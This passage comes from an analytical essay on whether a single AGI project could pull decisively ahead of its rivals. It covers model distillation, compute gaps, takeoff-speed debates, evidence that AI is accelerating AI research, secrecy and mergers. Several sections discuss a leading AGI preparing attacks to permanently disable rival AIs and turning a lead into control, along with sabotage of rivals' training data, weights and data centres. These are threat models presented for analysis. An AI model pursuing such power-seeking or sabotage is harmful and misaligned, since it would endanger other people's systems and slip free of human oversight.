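A follower can also train its model on the answers of a rival's model. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way, and about 4 billion are enough to transfer much of the reasoning skill of DeepSeek's R1 to another model. How much carries over depends on the size of the model being trained. R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition. A model trained on its answers scored 72.6% with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), but only 28.9% with 1.5 billion. Followers can use this method only if the leader lets outsiders use its best model.

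Stealing a model's weights would be the fastest way to catch up, because the thief could skip training. No such theft of a leading company's best model seems to have been publicly confirmed in 2025 or 2026. US officials floated sanctions over alleged "model theft" in July 2026, but people also use that phrase for training on a rival model's answers.

Rivals can buy the same chips, sometimes from each other. In October 2025, Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million of Google's AI chips, although Google develops competing models. US export controls restrict which chips Chinese companies can buy, so some rent chips through cloud services or use smuggled ones.

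### The cryptography case of December 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic showed that its models could do original research in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank logins, messages and state secrets private. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and to find a new attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected any system in use.

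A more serious discovery became public on 2 December, when three US agencies announced that AI companies had told them of "recent discoveries" that affected the security of some cryptography in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but one of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. British officials confirmed that an undisclosed discovery existed (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). As Soghoian (2026) understood it in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, everyone who knew the details was sworn to secrecy.

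On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that in recent months, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had "separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet". The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, but they didn't affect the official US post-quantum standards. Both companies had promptly told the government, and they now planned to finish moving their own systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than previously planned. They withheld the names of the affected algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, noted that outsiders still couldn't tell whether the findings only weakened some mathematical assumptions or broke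 the algorithms completely.

The case is good evidence that neither company was alone at this level. Each had a model that helped it find unknown flaws in cryptography in everyday use. The US government also learned of the flaws before the public did, so it could prepare for attacks that used them.

However, the companies haven't said whether they found the same weaknesses or different ones. Without the dates, outsiders can't calculate the lag, which might be a few days or several months. The second team may also have had a hint, because Anthropic's July results had already shown that such research was possible. And both companies are American and have huge computing budgets, so we can learn little from their near-tie about Chinese or smaller developers. The companies warned that "American labs are not the only research labs".

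There is also a selection effect, because the public hears about such discoveries only when someone reports them. A company that found a weakness by itself and kept quiet would be missing from the record, so we can't infer from one known case of simultaneous discovery how often only one company knows about a weakness.

### Computing power

A rival with an equally good model may still be much weaker, because power also depends on how many copies each side can run. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI together, and OpenAI's advantage was even larger. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

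Cheaper models can make up for some of this. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Prices include profit margins, so the difference in computation is probably smaller. Still, a follower with an efficient model may get far more work out of each chip.

Less computing power also makes it harder to catch up. *Keeping up with the GPTs* concludes that followers probably can't overcome a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. Better ideas are unlikely to be enough, since the richest companies also produced many of the most important ones. Copying helps both sides. Even a follower that understood a new method at once might need three months for a training run, during which the leader would move further ahead. Training on a rival model's answers might reduce the computation needed several-fold, which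 is the largest saving of the three but still less than tenfold.

Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders despite this disadvantage. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the difference in computing power hasn't changed much over time. If so, the lag could grow as American companies build far larger data centres. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

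If progress speeds up, a constant lag in months can mean a growing gap in capability. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and that open-weight models trail the leading models by 5.7 months. The leading models can therefore complete tasks about twice as long. If the doubling time fell to one month and the lag stayed the same, that ratio would rise to about 50.

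## Could a lead of a few months become decisive?

The main reply to the objection is that a lead of only a few months could still be decisive. An AGI could do the research that produces its more capable successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. If each successor does that research faster than the last, the leader might make more progress in three months than in the previous three years. Rivals that reached AGI a few months later would then be too far behind to catch up.

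### The Yudkowsky–Hanson debate

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson debated this in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI could go from roughly human level to far beyond it in weeks or even hours, which he called "FOOM". Hanson thought it very unlikely that one project could outgrow the rest of the world.

Yudkowsky's central argument was that earlier sources of progress couldn't improve themselves. Natural selection produced the human brain, but this didn't make natural selection better at designing brains. Scientists invent better tools, but they still think with the same kind of brain. An AI that redesigned itself to be more intelligent would also become better at designing AI.

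He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others. If each split causes slightly less than one further split on average, the reaction dies out, and if it causes slightly more than one, the reaction grows exponentially. The physicists added the layers steadily, but the pile's behaviour changed abruptly when it passed that threshold.

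Hanson thought economic growth could become much faster. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 1,000 years or so under farming, and every 15 years under industry. Another jump of similar size would bring the doubling time down to weeks or months. But he doubted that the growth would stay in one place. Farming and industry made their pioneers rich, but other people copied the pioneers, and every part of an economy depends on improvements made in the other parts. A project that traded would share its gains, while one that cut itself off would have to make everything it needed better than the whole world could.

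Much of the disagreement was about whether AI progress comes in large lumps. If intelligence depends on a few deep insights, one team might find the decisive one and jump ahead. Yudkowsky pointed out that human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains and are only about three times as large, yet only humans have been to the Moon. But if intelligence depends on thousands of small tricks and a large store of knowledge, no team is likely to find most of them first. Hanson later used citations as a rough measure of how much single papers matter, and saw no sign that progress in computer science was lumpier than in other fields.

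The evidence since then partly supports both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Language models use a fairly simple, general learning method, as Yudkowsky might have expected, but they also need an enormous amount of human writing, which fits Hanson's view better. Models that reason at length before answering are probably the clearest example of a lump. OpenAI found that method first, and a rival matched its first such model within about four months. So lumps do occur, but this one was far too small to settle the race.

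### Christiano's slow takeoff

In 2018, Paul Christiano gave the best-known argument for a slow takeoff, which he defined as one where world economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A country would then see several years of startling growth before growth became explosive.

His main reason was that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at AI research, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse. Companies will use that AI because it will be valuable, so progress will already be faster when the excellent one appears. He answered the comparison with chimpanzees by arguing that natural selection wasn't selecting animals for their ability to build technology, so that ability could appear suddenly as a by-product. AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems at every stage and will notice partial success.

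"Slow takeoff" is a misleading term. Kokotajlo reports that Christiano expected a future "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". At that speed, a century of change would take one to ten years.

Kokotajlo accepted this forecast and argued in 2019 that one project could still come to dominate. He pointed out that iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and that a fighter plane could usually shoot down planes built 30 years earlier until it ran out of ammunition. He concluded that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world of 30 years before. If history ran 10 times faster, a lead of 3 years would give the same advantage, and if it ran 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 years would.

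A project doesn't have to invent more than everyone else combined to get such a lead. In Kokotajlo's toy model, each project can use all published innovations plus the ones it has kept secret. Suppose the leader keeps 60 innovations a year to itself and each of nine rivals keeps 50. After five years, the leader can use 50 more innovations than any one rival, although the rivals together have invented far more than the leader. If having more innovations speeds up research, the gap grows faster.

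He thought it feasible to keep secrets for long enough. He didn't expect leaks and spying to become 10 to 100 times faster, because the people and institutions would be much the same. The Soviet Union had spies in the American atomic bomb project and still needed four more years to build its own bomb. Investors or a parent company could also fund the leader while it kept its best work off the market.

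However, the numbers in his central scenario are inconsistent. He equated a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but a speed-up of 10 to 100 times gives only 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead would be worth 30 years only if the speed-up were at least 60-fold. The leads between top companies in 2026 were more like two or three months, and a three-month lead would need a 120-fold speed-up to be worth as much, which is outside Christiano's range. The argument still works if a leader can lengthen its lead through secrecy. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial machinery from spreading abroad, though Kokotajlo thought a whole economy leaks more than one company.

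The leading companies also sell access to their AI, which limits what they can keep to themselves. *Paths to singleton*, an essay that sorts takeoff arguments by their assumptions, notes that a project might keep its algorithms secret and still find it most profitable to rent out its AI. A rich rival could then use the rented AI to build its own. The essay also says this could end if the leader stopped trying to make money and put all its AI to work on improving itself.

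### A leader and a follower on the same path

A simple equation shows when a lead of fixed length becomes more valuable. Let *x* be a project's capability, and suppose it grows according to

d*x*/d*t* = *k* · *x*^*p*

The left side is the speed of improvement, and *k* sets the general pace. The exponent *p* describes how much a project's current capability helps it improve. A project that is twice as capable improves twice as fast if *p* is 1, and four times as fast if *p* is 2. Suppose also that the follower goes through exactly the same stages as the leader, three months later.

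If *p* is below 1, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's falls towards 1. With *p* = ½, capability grows with the square of the time since the start. After one year, the leader is (1 ÷ 0.75)² = 1.78 times as capable as the follower. After ten years, it is only (10 ÷ 9.75)² = 1.05 times as capable. The absolute difference is about 11 times as large by then, but both projects have grown so much that the difference matters less.

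If *p* is exactly 1, growth is exponential and the ratio stays constant:

leader ÷ follower = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

| Capability doubles every | Ratio with a one-month lead | With a three-month lead | With a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| year | 1.06 | 1.19 | 1.41 |
| three months | 1.26 | 2 | 4 |
| month | 2 | 8 | 64 |
| week | about 20 | about 8,000 | about 67 million |

The same three-month lead can therefore be a minor or an overwhelming advantage. At the recent doubling time of 5.7 months for AI hacking tasks, a three-month lead amounts to a factor of about 1.4.

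If *p* is above 1, the ratio grows without limit. The equation gives infinite capability on a definite date, so it must stop being accurate before that date, as the project runs short of chips, electricity or something else. With *p* = 2, the ratio is 1 + (lead ÷ time left until that date). A three-month lead gives a ratio of 1.25 a year before the date, 4 a month before, and about 92 a day before. A follower could therefore seem to be keeping up until shortly before it lost.

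A leader may also have to face several rivals at once. If capabilities add up, four equal rivals together are four times as strong as one, so the leader must be more than two doublings ahead to outmatch them. With a three-month lead, capabilities must then double in less than six and a half weeks. Against ten equal rivals, the leader must be more than 3.3 doublings ahead, so capabilities must double in less than about four weeks.

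The equation leaves out copying. Suppose the follower also closes a fixed share of the gap every month through leaks, hiring and published papers. With *p* = 1, the follower then catches up however fast the leader grows. At 10% a month, a follower that starts with half the leader's capability reaches three quarters of it in about seven months. With *p* = 2, the follower gains on the leader only while that monthly share is larger than the growth rate the follower would have without copying. Even a modest rate of copying can therefore keep a race close for years, but it is no longer enough once self-improvement is fast.

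### What self-improvement would need

Economists call *p* an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computation a developer needs to train a model to a given level. The computation needed to match the text prediction of GPT-2, a model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026. If 1% more efficiency leads to more than 1% faster discovery of further improvements, progress accelerates without extra researchers or chips.

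In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, this elasticity is well below 1, because new ideas get harder to find. AI adds another loop, in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which finds better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues calculated how strong this loop would have to be by multiplying three numbers. Progress becomes self-sustaining if the product is above 1.

- Algorithmic efficiency and the effort spent on research have both roughly tripled each year, so a 1% increase in effort yields about 1% more efficiency. This gives a value of 1.
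- A 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by about 6.5%, if capability is the exponential of Epoch AI's index.
- The least certain number is how much more productive research becomes when a model gains one point on that index.

The last number must therefore be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. A rough estimate from the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, so the loop had about 60% of the strength it needed. Cunningham and colleagues called the calibration very rough but saw ample evidence that the figure has been rising.

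The result could easily be off in either direction. If research effort now grows much faster than threefold a year because AI agents do so much of it, each unit of effort yields less and the threshold is higher. The calculation also leaves out the revenue from better models, which buys more chips for training even better ones. This loop could accelerate progress even when the research loop can't, but it runs more slowly, and rivals with paying customers benefit from it too.

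Crossing the threshold might also produce only a temporary spurt. If training depends on two necessary processes that each use half the computation, and AI improves one until it needs almost no computation, efficiency only doubles. After that, progress depends on the other process. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considered algorithms that help a lot in large training runs but hardly at all in small ones. Because of these algorithms, part of past algorithmic progress depended on growing hardware and wouldn't continue without it. He expected this to slow progress only slightly.

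Accelerating progress would produce a lone AGI only if the acceleration were quick compared with the lead. A training run for a new model commonly takes three to six months, so a project that is three months ahead might complete only one new generation, or none, before its rival reaches the level the leader started from. Unless that generation is a huge improvement, the rival could still catch up. Some improvements, such as better software around the model or extra training on particular skills, don't need a full training run, and an AI might learn to improve itself in ways that nobody uses today. But researchers have to test their ideas on large numbers of chips, and even an AGI that thought a thousand times faster than a person would have to wait for chip factories and power stations, which take years to build.

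### From a lead to control

A leader that is far more capable still has to turn its capability into control before the others catch up. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this step in a draft on what they call the polarity problem, the question of whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future. In the simplest version, the first AGI prepares an attack that would permanently disable its rival, and the second prepares a defence as soon as it is able to. The first AGI wins if

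attack time < lag + defence time

If the second AGI is 90 days behind and needs 30 days to prepare its defence, the first has 120 days to attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also treat the lag, the attack time and the defence time as uncertain. With an average lag of 60 days, an attack that takes about 6 days and a defence that takes about 3 days, a single winner is nearly certain. With a lag of 15 days and an attack that takes about 30 days, the chance of a single winner falls to 0.3%.

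The condition does not depend directly on takeoff time, because both AGIs need the same time to develop. Speed still affects it through the attack time, since a leader that improves quickly during its lead can probably prepare an attack sooner. The condition is therefore compatible with the growth equation, in which speed is decisive.

The model is too favourable to the attacker in one respect, because nobody in it starts to prepare a defence until the second AGI exists. People can prepare much earlier with weaker AI, as the US government did when it told operators of sensitive networks to speed up their move to new cryptography. If a defence is ready before the first AGI arrives, the lag doesn't matter, at least for the kind of attack the defence was built for.

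An attack may also take a long time. In the student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) points out that German chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938 but nobody tested a bomb until July 1945. A discovery has to be turned into a working weapon, and the weapon has to give its owner control. Wu argues that rivals need only find something that counters it, which is usually quicker than achieving dominance. An AGI might need only days to break into a rival's computers and sabotage its training runs, but gaining power through elections or by buying up the world's chips would probably take longer than a lead of a few months.

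More rivals make the leader's task harder, because it has to meet the time condition for each of them while dividing its resources among the attacks. If it had an 80% chance of defeating each of five rivals, and the outcomes were independent, it would have only a 33% chance of defeating them all. The outcomes might not be independent, though, since one flaw in widely used software could expose everyone. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that an AGI may not know whether it is really first. If it might be second, someone else could strike before it is ready, which makes attacking riskier and defence more attractive.

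Rivals who see a leader pulling ahead can also join forces. A leader that could beat any one of them may be unable to beat them all together, as in Europe in 1910. In the toy model of secrets, nine rivals each hoard 50 innovations a year. If they pooled their innovations and there were no duplicates, they would have 2,250 after five years, compared with the leader's 300. A coalition could also refuse to sell the leader chips, or punish attempts to seize other people's computers.

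Kokotajlo doubted that this would work for AI research, which he thought depends on a few unusually able people talking face to face and so is harder to share than goods are to trade. This objection has become weaker as AI agents do more of the research, because a company can share a model more easily than it can share its best researchers. He also noted that a successful coalition could itself count as one project with a decisive advantage. But a coalition of many members that must agree before acting is quite unlike the single agent in the usual scenario.

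Timing is a bigger problem for coalitions. Governments and competing companies would have to notice the leader's advantage, agree on what it meant, and act together. If capability doubled every year, they would have time. If it doubled every month and the coalition took six months to organise, the leader would be 64 times as capable as at the start, and any member that had been waiting for the others would have fallen further behind.

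### Is progress already speeding up?

Two sets of data from late 2026 bear on this question, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen after the first stage of training, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but wanted companies to have a common measure for safety standards. The data covered 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code.

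METR calculated that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Cotra and Denain (2026) call this acceleration striking in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. It is the kind of change one would expect if AI had begun to speed up its own development.

But the starting rate was unusually low. Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved enormously over that time, mostly through later stages of training that pretraining loss doesn't capture. Kaplan (2026) notes this limitation in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which gives Anthropic's own loss curve. A sevenfold change in the rate therefore doesn't mean that the overall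 pace of AI progress changed sevenfold.

The timing also has an ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, and that when it solved the problem in about March 2026, the accumulated research and unused computing capacity took effect together. This would produce the same bend in the curve without any self-improvement, and the faster rate would end once OpenAI had used up the backlog. gw offered this only as the default explanation, to be kept unless another fits better, so it doesn't rule out a contribution from AI.

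The evidence from Anthropic covers its whole research process. A METR team spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. The speed estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

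Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because the company wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a small real example of the hoarding in Kokotajlo's model. Unreleased models matter too, because the public models alone could fit one sudden jump followed by the old rate of progress, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

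Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, worked out what it would take to double the pace of progress. Because progress also comes from bigger computers, algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need chips for experiments. If labour and chips matter equally, progress on algorithms grows with the square root of labour, so AI would have to make researchers 4 to 9 times as productive. After several months, as researchers use up the easier ideas, the required multiple might be about 10. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12.

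This calculation can support either side. A tenfold increase in productivity that only doubles the pace of progress suggests steeply diminishing returns, which favour followers. But the pace can still keep increasing if AI raises productivity fast enough, and Cotra's simple extrapolation of compounding acceleration reaches superintelligence within a year.

Anthropic's acceleration may also have a less dramatic cause. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's rate of progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's rate doubled only in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic benefited from the same training method a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise found that three of four measures sped up around when reasoning models appeared, while the fourth,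 a coding test with few attempts and no outside tools, did not.

If nostalgebraist is right, the history is rather encouraging for followers. OpenAI doubled its pace first and took the lead, but Anthropic then doubled its own pace and caught up, so OpenAI's earlier speed-up didn't compound into a lasting advantage. A speed-up that stays inside one company is much more dangerous. A leader that moves twice as fast as its rival makes two years of progress in one, so a three-month lead grows to 15 months after a year, measured by the time the rival would need to reach the leader's level.

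Google DeepMind's account was calmer at first. In October 2026, it reported no significant acceleration in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed an unusually strong model to more computing power and investment. The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements may be true, because AI can contribute a lot to progress without making it faster than before, for instance by making up for ideas that are getting harder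 to find.

If one company were pulling away, its rivals' lag should grow in months as well as in capability. The public record doesn't show this so far. The best open-weight model of November 2026 came out about two months behind the commercial leaders, after most of a year in which OpenAI's loss had been falling at the faster rate. But a company pulling away would have good reason to keep its best model out of public view.

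## Could secrecy, mergers or force keep one project alone?

A project could also end up alone without growing much faster than its rivals. It might hide its AI, find a method nobody else is using, merge with its competitors, or sabotage them.

### Using the best model only in-house

A developer that releases its best model shows rivals what is possible and lets them train on the model's answers. It can avoid both by using the model only inside the company. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander, who worked on a well-known scenario about AI that automates AI research, predicted that companies would release few new models during an intelligence explosion because they would rather spend the resources on speeding it up. Superintelligence could then appear in a data centre while the world outside looked much as before.

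Open-weight models would be little help in that scenario. Alexander put them a year or two behind the leaders, and the explosion took only a year or two. When the leaders passed human level, the open models would therefore be only somewhat better than the best models of 2025. In 2026, analysts measured shorter lags of about three to ten months, so this argument works only if the explosion is also shorter.

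However, those lags compare public models. The leader's real lead is longer than the public lag only if it holds its models back for longer than its rivals do. Suppose the leader finishes a model in January and releases it in June, and a rival releases an equally good one in September. The public lag is three months. If the rival released its model as soon as it was ready, it was really eight months behind. If it also held its model back for five months, it finished in April and was three months behind.

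The public can't judge the state of AI from the models it can use, because unreleased models produced remarkable results in late 2026. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says Its AI Disproved the Smooth 4D Poincaré Conjecture*, reported OpenAI's announcement that one of these models had disproved this conjecture, a famous problem in topology. The company's papers describe a space with the same topology as a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. A proof-checking program accepted the central theorem, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026). The cryptographic weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic reported the same week also came from tests of unreleased models. But these results don't show how far ahead unreleased models are, since a company might get such a result a few weeks or a year before releasing the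 model.

The cryptography case also shows a limit of secrecy. Two competitors had models of this kind at about the same time, and customers could use neither. A company with a secret AGI can't conclude that its rivals have none just because they haven't announced one.

Keeping a model secret for a few months is fairly easy, and there can be good reasons to do it. Anthropic tests its models' cryptographic abilities before release partly so that defenders have time to act. Keeping an AGI secret for years would be much harder. Its developer could keep selling older models, but would lose customers whenever a rival released something better.

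The leading project would also have to keep out spies. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a five-level scale of computer security on which only the highest level would stop a top-priority operation by a powerful state. AI companies were generally at level two or three, and a few months of quick fixes couldn't get them to level four or five. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that one undiscovered flaw in the iPhone or the chat program Slack would be enough to spy on most AI companies. A state that stole the model would still need chips and skilled staff to run and improve it, but the leader would no longer be the only one that had it.

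Almost all the evidence that rivals catch up within months comes from models that companies released. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which other laboratories work out how a new model functions after its developer deploys it to users. Those laboratories would have much less information if the developer kept the model inside the company, so past lags probably understate how long a secret lead could last.

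Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion. He expects several companies to keep releasing models in quick succession, each modestly better than the last, but he grants that AI used only internally, with no competition, would be risky. Kokotajlo argued in 2025 that training AGI in secret would be unsafe, because only a few insiders would be looking for signs of misalignment, and unethical, because those same people could gain enormous power before anyone outside knew about it.

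### A method nobody else has

Secrecy works much better if rivals don't know there is anything to look for. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, describes such a case in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He thinks that language models will never become superintelligent, and that a small group will eventually find a different learning method that does.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. Its outer layer, the cortex, consists of about 100 million similar units and can learn anything from farming to rocket design. The cortex's blueprint has to fit into a fairly small genome and, as Yudkowsky also stressed, differs little from a chimpanzee's. He concludes that the underlying method is probably simple, although nobody has worked it out despite decades of trying.

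He expects the new method to need remarkably few resources:

- Training would take about a thousandth of the computation that went into the language models of 2022, or roughly 2 × 10²² FLOP. Karnofsky's estimate for a human-level AI was 50 million times as high. Researchers with about ten data-centre chips might finish in a couple of weeks.
- Getting from the first impressive result to superintelligence would take at most about 30 person-years of research. The *AI 2027* scenario assumes millions.
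- This last stretch would take no more than about two years, and a single training run might cover all of it.

Byrnes doubts that anyone would sell or even use an early version. Until the method can do something language models can't, few people will care about it. The developers won't need revenue to pay for computers, and their engineers will have more important work than preparing a product. By the time the method attracts attention, it may already have produced a superintelligence.

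If this is right, the objection is much weaker, because the developer wouldn't have grown powerful from earlier versions and no rival would be a few months behind with the same method. The world would still have language models, probably much better than today's. Byrnes thinks a superintelligence could outbid or overpower them, so it would still be alone in the relevant sense.

A long reply to Byrnes's post disputes that the change would be sudden, citing Christiano's argument that a worse version comes first. That version might already be useful when combined with a language model. It would also need far more computation, so it would first become practical on a huge cluster. On this view, a big company would automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. The reply also disputes Byrnes's comparison to AlphaZero, the successor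 to AlphaGo Zero. Getting from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one took perhaps 30 to 300 times as much computation, and chess and Go programs in general took many years to pass through the human range.

Half of the method may be useless to people copying a finished design, though evolution seems to support the reply that it should be worth something. Evolution can only build a brain through small changes that are each useful, but people who copy the result don't have to follow the order in which it evolved. The steam engine developed from cruder engines that all worked, yet someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

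In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander gives a reason to expect large companies to take over any new method. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared five years before ChatGPT, and developers spent most of that time scaling up. They now have the computers, so they could apply a new method at full scale quickly. But he also expects them to avoid risky alternatives while language models keep improving, which would leave those alternatives to a small group. Big computers also give little advantage in discovering a method that needs only ten chips.

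Events since 2025 have made one of Byrnes's assumptions look weaker. He expected language models to remain research tools, comparable to a search engine, and never to become autonomous researchers. By September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude led about a quarter of its AI research and development. This makes it more likely that language models will at least help to find whatever comes next, though it doesn't prove that they will reach superintelligence themselves. If they do help, the companies that own them would probably hear of the discovery early. Byrnes guessed that his new method was 5 to 25 years away, and the later it arrives, the stronger the other AI in the world will be.

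His scenario also implies that the AGI wouldn't stay alone for long if the method leaked. He estimates that tens of thousands of groups worldwide could then train their own. If the remaining work takes 30 person-years and can be split evenly, 100 researchers could finish it in under four months. To stay alone for longer, the first AGI or its developer would have to keep the method secret or stop the others by force.

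### One merged or national project

Competitors can also disappear by merging. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines three pressures that might combine the Western projects into one, and finds that none makes a merger inevitable.

Training may become too expensive for several companies to afford, but the number of projects that can survive also depends on revenue. Suppose that building an AGI costs $200 billion and that customers will pay a total of $500 billion for AGI services. Two companies that split the market evenly would each receive $250 billion and make a profit. With a third, each would receive about $167 billion and lose money. High costs can therefore still leave two companies, and antitrust law makes it harder for those two to merge.

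Automated research might also put one project so far ahead that the others no longer matter. Forethought suggests that governments could prevent this by making the leader sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. They could also make it sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computation. Such rules would cap the lead only if governments adopted and enforced them before the leader became too powerful to regulate.

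Governments may want a single project for national security. In 2024, a US congressional commission recommended developing AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. But a government can get much of what it wants through contracts and partnerships. In the cryptography case, Anthropic and OpenAI consulted closely with US officials about what to disclose and when, while remaining competitors.

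A merger of all Western projects would still leave China as a competitor. The combined project would have more chips than any single company has now, which could lengthen its lead over China, but it might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. Forethought points out that China could respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal the model, or blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. The lead could therefore shrink, and by the definition used here the Western AGI would be alone only if it were large.

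An international project with both the United States and China as members would avoid this problem and, if it worked, would produce a lone AGI by agreement. But it would need reliable ways to detect secret projects, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that policymakers have shown less interest in an international consortium. A merger within one country is much easier to arrange but would do much less to keep one project alone.

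### Sabotage

A project that can't outrun or absorb its rivals might attack them, since each month of delay it caused would add a month to its lead. Hendrycks and colleagues focus more on attacks in the other direction. They argue that a state would sabotage any rival that seemed close to an AI monopoly, because the state would be in danger whether the rival controlled its AI or lost control of it. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because either could retaliate and destroy the attacker.

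The attacks they describe range from subtle to violent. Spies find out what a project is doing. Insiders or hackers then tamper with its training data or model weights, so that the finished AI performs worse than expected and nobody is sure why. Training is unpredictable even without sabotage, which makes such interference hard to notice. If this fails, the attacker can openly disable a data centre's cooling systems or power supply or, as a last resort, fire missiles at the building.

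A project would be hard to protect from attack, because data centres above ground can't currently withstand hypersonic missiles. Building them underground would take three to five times as long and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could sabotage the construction. That cost looks less prohibitive than it did in 2025, since Anthropic alone has committed about $900 billion, nearly all of it to computing. But the years of delay would still be a serious handicap in a race that companies measure in months.

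These weaknesses apply to every large project, so a leader could exploit them too. But the leader has the harder task, because to stay alone it has to disable every serious rival and keep doing so as they rebuild, while any one of them may be able to stop the leader. An attack could also start a war, and that risk is especially hard to justify for a project that is already ahead. A power in second place that expects to lose everything has more reason to risk an attack. Alexander imagines that China learns the United States will have superintelligence three months before China does. Unless the two could agree on a joint project, China would then have to give in or do something drastic, such as bombing American data centres.

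Deterrence of this kind depends on rivals seeing the threat in time. They can see a giant data centre from a satellite, but they can't tell from the outside whether it is serving customers or training a superintelligence. If a company made its breakthrough in secret, rivals might not react until it was too late. If a small group trained Byrnes's AGI on ten chips, they would have no obvious target. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that better algorithms and chips gradually reduce the need for large data centres, so sabotage can slow AI progress but probably can't stop it permanently.

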